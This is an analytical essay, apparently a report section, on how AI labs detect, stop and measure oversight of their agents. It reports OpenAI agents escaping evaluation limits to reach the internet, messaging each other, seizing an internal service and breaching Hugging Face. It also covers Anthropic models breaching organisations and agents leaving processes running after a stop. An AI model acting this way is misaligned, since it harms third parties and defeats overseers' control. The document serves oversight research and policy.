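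OpenAI has published enough dates to work out a rough time budget for the breach of Hugging Face. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the row on Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| What happened | When | Who noticed, and when | When the company disclosed it |
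|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in training reached the internet without permission | By May 26 | A team inside OpenAI, in late May | By August 26 |
| OpenAI agents took control of an internal software service | From June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring tools, on June 27 and July 5 | By August 26 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, before July 16; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | July 21, five days after Hugging Face |
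| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta has also reported its models hacking real systems during testing.

After OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, its agents regained internet access on July 8 and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI therefore had about three days to notice and stop them before the first theft. Its security alert came on July 19, eleven days after the agents regained access, and it began containing them the next day. The breach had ended six days before the alert, so even an immediate shutdown would have come too late to stop it.

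Hugging Face had to protect itself in the meantime. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know who was responsible, The Record reports. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI had also been affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, and realised that its own agents were the attackers when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

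The earlier events show that fast detection isn't enough to stop a problem. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert one day after agents compromised the internal service. Staff investigated and correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A second alert came on July 5, after the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI took the service offline that day, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. A day later, agents regained internet access by a different route.

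A team at OpenAI had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't understand what the agents had been doing. By the strict definition of detection, OpenAI didn't detect the problem in May.

Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI could have restarted it with the other weakness still in place. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders have checked only part of the timeline. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13. The dates of the June alert and the final response therefore rest on OpenAI's own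 account.

In September, OpenAI detected another model's escape in 15 minutes. Its monitors weren't running on the July evaluations, so the quicker detection may not mean that the company has become faster. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records from the July incident and found that it would have raised a flag, so the company could have detected the problem with tools it already had.

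### Controls without a named owner

Investigations like OpenAI's begin after something has gone wrong. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried to find weaknesses in advance. They used hazard analysis methods designed for complex systems, where an accident can happen even though no single part has failed. The four researchers, one of them at Oxford and one at the organisation SaferAI, imagined a typical AI company that uses coding agents, based on public documents such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks and risk reports.

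They analysed this company in three ways. They listed who is supposed to control what, and noted anything the documents left out. They asked what would happen if someone failed to use an individual control, such as shutting down an agent, or used it wrongly or too late. Finally, they looked at how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a loss of control.

The list of controls had gaps at the top. The documents describe in some detail how companies monitor agents and restrict their access. But four important controls have no named owner:

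- keeping the policy on what agents can access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents name someone who can authorise a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who can withdraw that permission. Carlucci and colleagues say the companies may have someone responsible for this internally, but an outsider can't tell who would have to decide in the middle part of the time budget.

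Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of shutdowns is mostly about delay. Someone may see the need to stop an agent but have to wait for a procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue. Even a prompt stop can fail, because the agent may have started other processes that carry on without it, or its work may already have passed into other systems. For any action that affects safety, they would require oversight to be faster than the agent. Where it isn't, they would slow the agent down or hold back its output until the checks catch up.

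They found the same problem with monitoring done only after a session ends. Reviewers face a different problem because a pull request comes with the agent's own explanation of what it did. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may just confirm that the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. It would explain the colleague's approval in the skipped-files case.

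They didn't test this claim, but a company easily could by giving two randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same planted faults and hiding the agent's explanation from one group. If reviewers caught 60% of the faults without the explanation and 45% with it, the explanation would be making them worse at finding faults. The explanation could also help, since a clear account of what the code should do can make a mistake easier to spot.

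The analysis is based on documents about how companies are supposed to work, so it can't establish how often any of these failures happen. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank them by likelihood or severity, and they acknowledge that other analysts could reach different results. An AI model generated the initial list of some 250 ways that controls could fail, and a second copy of the model grouped them into a few dozen types. The paper appeared in June 2026, and the events of that summer match several of these types. Those matches are only weak support for the analysis, because such a long list would match something in almost any incident. The list is more useful as a set of things to test.

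### What a stop leaves running

OpenAI's response on July 20 is good evidence that a company can stop a large amount of AI research at once. After finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that provides the closed environments where models train. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused it for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

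The shutdown worked partly because so much of the training depended on one service. The breach was already over, so the shutdown didn't test whether people could stop a problem in time. The case for stopping was also about as strong as it could be, so the shutdown doesn't show that OpenAI would act on a warning as ambiguous as the one on June 27.

A later restriction shows how much work can continue after a stop. On August 7, OpenAI confined the upcoming GPT-6 Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the fall.

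These percentages imply that before the restriction, the other models had about 293 units for every 100 that Astra-class models had. Astra-class models lost 59.2 of those 100 units, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50.3 units, which was a 17.2% increase for them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

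Total training fell by only about 2%, but anyone who looked just at Astra would conclude that OpenAI had stopped more than half of the work.

The restriction may have served its purpose, which was to secure Astra, and the same amount of computing may be safer when it goes to less capable models. But people at OpenAI still had about as much training to oversee, and teams had probably rearranged some of it in a hurry. A company that reports a pause should therefore also report how its total amount of training changed.

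The figures cover one week and only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with teams switching to other models, and researchers told the company the same, but this doesn't prove that they switched. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the computing power in Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. Some of the fall may reflect those tests finishing, or the restriction may have interrupted them.

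### Stop drills

A company could hold stop drills to test its whole response to a problem safely, before an emergency. Staff would receive a realistic warning about an agent, decide what to do and, if necessary, shut the agent down, while someone records how long each step takes.

Partial precedents include the simulator test for nuclear operators and an exercise in which OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases of model misbehaviour with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than was caught originally, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The exercise tested detection, but not whether people would make the right decision or how long they would take.

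A drill could run as follows:

1. Staff choose a target, such as one agent, one team's agents or a shared service, and set a time limit based on how soon it could do lasting harm.
2. They instruct an agent in a closed environment to misbehave harmlessly, and leave the usual monitors to notice.
3. An observer notes when the monitor raises an alert, when the alert reaches someone who can order a stop, when that person decides, and when the agent takes its last action.
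4. Staff search for anything still running, including other agents that the target started, jobs waiting in a queue and credentials that still work.
5. They restart the work and record what the stop damaged.

The company would report the share of drills that finished within the limit, the longest time for each stage, and how often something kept running. Even if 12 monthly drills all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%.

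The timing should be unannounced and include weekends. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, when the person who understands a system may be hard to reach. The company would also have to decide in advance who has the authority to stop each target. Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find that information in the public record.

Drills are only useful if the decision is hard, and deciding to stop an agent that was plainly attacking another company would be easy. On June 27, responders saw strange activity from an evaluation that was supposed to involve hacking, and had to judge whether it had gone too far. A company could base drills on past warnings like this one and mix in harmless cases that look equally suspicious. Without the harmless cases, staff would learn to stop everything. Carlucci and colleagues point out that needless stops can interrupt an operation halfway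 and make people less willing to trust the next warning.

Automatic pauses could remove some of the delay. CyberScoop reports that under OpenAI's new rules, staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work pauses if the problem remains unresolved. This helps when nobody responds, but it might not have helped on June 27, when someone responded and decided that the evaluation could continue. A monitor that OpenAI built for long-running sessions can also pause the agent and alert the user, who may then let it continue. That user is often the person who most wants the result, so drills should record how often people override a correct pause.

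An agent that stops when told is the easiest kind to stop, so in some drills staff could instruct the agent to keep working for as long as it can, in an environment they can cut off from outside. The time they take to cut off the environment is the better estimate of how long it would take to stop an agent that doesn't cooperate.

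## Who does the measuring and what the results decide

A company that runs its own stop drills also grades them. It usually chooses which measures of oversight to track, collects the data and decides what to publish. Even results that outsiders can trust have little effect unless somebody has to act on them.

### How figures can mislead

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every figure is correct. Suppose a company tracks ten measures of oversight, and its oversight doesn't change from one quarter to the next. The measures will still vary a little, so about five will improve by chance. If the company publishes only those five, it will seem to be making progress. It could prevent this by announcing its measures in advance and publishing all the results. Anthropic's June 2026 essay drew on previously unreported internal data, so readers couldn't know what else the company had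 measured.

AI models also do more and more of the rating. A Claude model judged Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, and an AI classifier decides which of OpenAI's agent tasks count as successes. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who says staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the output of another. Roon says people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

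A rater that resembles the system it rates may miss the same things. Replacing the rater can also change a measured result when nothing else has changed. Suppose 90 of every 100 agent tasks succeed. One classifier recognises all the successes but also accepts half of the failures, so the measured success rate is 95%. Its replacement also recognises all the successes but accepts 80% of the failures, so the measured rate rises to 98%. People can catch these errors by grading a random sample without seeing the classifier's grades. The company can also run the new classifier on old tasks before comparing results from before and after the change.

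Staff surveys are unreliable because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong about even whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down.

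Readers also need to know what a survey asked. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made employees about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research wanted to know how the question was worded and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood also wanted Anthropic to say so if it considered the survey low-effort.

A measure can stop working once people have a reason to improve it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose reviewers read 40 of every 100 changes closely, glance at another 40 and let 20 through unreviewed. Their review rate is 80%. Managers then set a target of 95%, and the reviewers meet it by glancing at more changes. That leaves less time for close reading, so they now read 35 closely and glance at 60. Oversight has got worse even though the review rate has risen.

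Planted tests can go wrong in a similar way. If a monitoring team's bonus depends on its detection rate, engineers may keep adjusting the monitor until it catches 95% of the company's 60 planted cases. But the monitor may only be detecting the case writer's habits, such as a favourite file name, and might still catch only 80% of cases written by somebody else. The company can avoid this by having a separate team write new cases for each test and keep them secret from the engineers.

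### METR's review of a risk report

Outside reviewers can find some of these problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, no participant believed it met the threshold.

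METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which came out in May, gives several reasons why the survey couldn't support Anthropic's claim:

- The most reassuring answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw no chance at all.
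- Five people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them but not with those whose answers implied less risk, so any corrections could only make the model look safer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had received only summaries of the exchanges.
- One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a no.
- The survey's title mentioned the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards lower answers.

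A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if people only set the direction while AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results. It also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields.

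METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate a whole field of research, and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so in months of public use. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original risk report to go on. A safety claim can therefore be right even when the published evidence for it is inadequate. If it is right for reasons that the company's own evidence doesn't cover, the company may not notice when those reasons stop applying.

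METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also asked Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, rated the risk from automated research "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company gave this rating with noticeably less conviction because its best tests could no longer distinguish between strong models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review but had not done so, as thezvi's *Anthropic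 Risk Report* noted at the time. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's report that autumn.

### METR's assessment of research speed

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. It worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, staff surveys, internal documents on autonomous research and about 15 interviews. According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld a few items.

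The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. An index of benchmark scores gave a similar figure of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed, with a lot of uncertainty, roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

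Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only about twice as fast. If half of the work became 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, didn't change, the whole would take 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24 of the original time, which is a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

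METR's main conclusions cover the speed of research, its causes and what might limit it, but not oversight. The Indian Express reports that human researchers "remain in control of the process", but METR's finding is narrower. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and seldom by contributing on its own. This doesn't show whether those people understand the work. The assessment does show how quickly a planted test can go out of date, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

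The redactions also kept outsiders from seeing most of METR's best evidence, including its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It accepted that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This is a serious weakness because the evidence was open to interpretation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team, and outsiders cannot check whether a different team would have reached the same conclusion.

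Outside evaluators can report their findings without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR was able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is weaker for measures of oversight. A rival can't train a better model by learning that Anthropic's reviewers catch 70% of planted faults, although a detailed list of the faults they miss could help an attacker.

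### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedding outside evaluators in their organisations. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes OpenAI's commitment as not yet fulfilled.

The six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up its right to block them. It can still ask the six to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

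These terms are much better than those of the November assessment, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded work, according to ETV Bharat. A lot will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. Access also varies by evaluator, and only METR has this level of it. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

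According to NDTV, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and let it use their models for free. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR can't do this work without access, which a company could decline to renew.

Another objection is that six people are too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He warns of "sampling error dressed up as assurance" when auditors check only what they have time to reach.

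He is right if the evaluators look wherever is convenient, but if they sample at random, they can calculate the error. Six people working full-time have about 3,000 hours every three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that each comprehension audit takes 45 hours, so 17 random audits would take 765 hours, or about a quarter of the team's time. Those audits would be enough to reveal a widespread loss of understanding, if METR chose to look for one. They would leave much less time for anything else, so Krell is right to suggest that the team should grow as the models become more capable.

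Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates from outside bodies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work.

### What would trigger a pause

Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed values at which its published figures would trigger limits. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from 26% to 60%, or if people at OpenAI intervened half as often, neither company would be obliged to act on the figure alone.

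Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for the speed of progress, a "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The analysis McCandlish promised is supposed to cover Anthropic's position relative to the threshold.

A numerical threshold might not have settled the matter. If the threshold were twice the earlier pace, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would include values on both sides of it. A company therefore has to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose it promises to restrict its agents if oversight catches fewer than 80% of planted faults, and a test catches 51 of 60. The measured rate is 85%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 92%. The company passes if the rule uses the measured rate, but fails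 if the whole interval must be above 80%. If the company hasn't specified which applies, the people who want to continue will probably use the measured rate.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pause after a failed comprehension audit. One critical gap in a team's understanding is enough to trigger it, so the pause depends on the auditors' judgement of which gaps are critical rather than on a percentage.

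Some researchers doubt that any precise rule can capture the real danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many of them worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors ever faster. One participant argued that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that risk.

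For example, a 50% limit on AI-led research might stop a company whose agents do routine work that everyone understands. It would permit one whose agents lead only 20% of the research but choose all the important experiments. The objection is weaker against an audit, which examines people's understanding directly. But a team could pass every audit while its models improved dangerously fast, so a company worried about speed would need another trigger. Bodkin and colleagues cite proposals including a cap on computing power for research into more capable models and a compulsory delay before a company uses a new model for AI research.

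An imperfect rule still seems better than none. If a company waits for a definition that fully captures the risk, it will have to decide whether to pause while it is under commercial pressure and has no agreed standard. It can instead set a provisional rule now and revise it on a fixed schedule, as long as it doesn't change the rule just after failing it.

### Reporting to governments in confidence

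Some figures are too sensitive for companies to publish willingly. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with four metrics: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. The last two measure the extent of automation more than they measure oversight.

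Their reasons are commercial sensitivity and employees' privacy, but confidentiality could also make the reports more honest. A company that counts more subversion incidents because it searched harder could explain this to officials, who could then ask its rivals how they searched. The data would also help governments make decisions that Chan and colleagues expect them to face, such as whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research.

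If an industry total shows 40 incidents across four companies, the public can't tell whether each had ten or one had 37. If only two companies report, each can work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. The public would also have to trust the officials' reading of evidence it can't see, much as it now has to trust METR's.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using these models internally, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of this risk, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

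The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count as one, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so most sabotaged experiments wouldn't qualify. SB 53 covers part of the oversight of internal AI research but leaves the choice of measures to the companies. It doesn't require them to test their reviewers or to show that staff understand what agents produce.

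Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts more emphasis on understanding. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, and can intervene or stop them. Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Article 14 also doesn't cover the work that Anthropic and OpenAI delegate to their agents. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not writing code to train a model, and the Act exempts research and development on AI systems before they reach the market. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent serious incidents involved models that the companies hadn't publicly deployed, and rules tied to public deployment don't cover such models.
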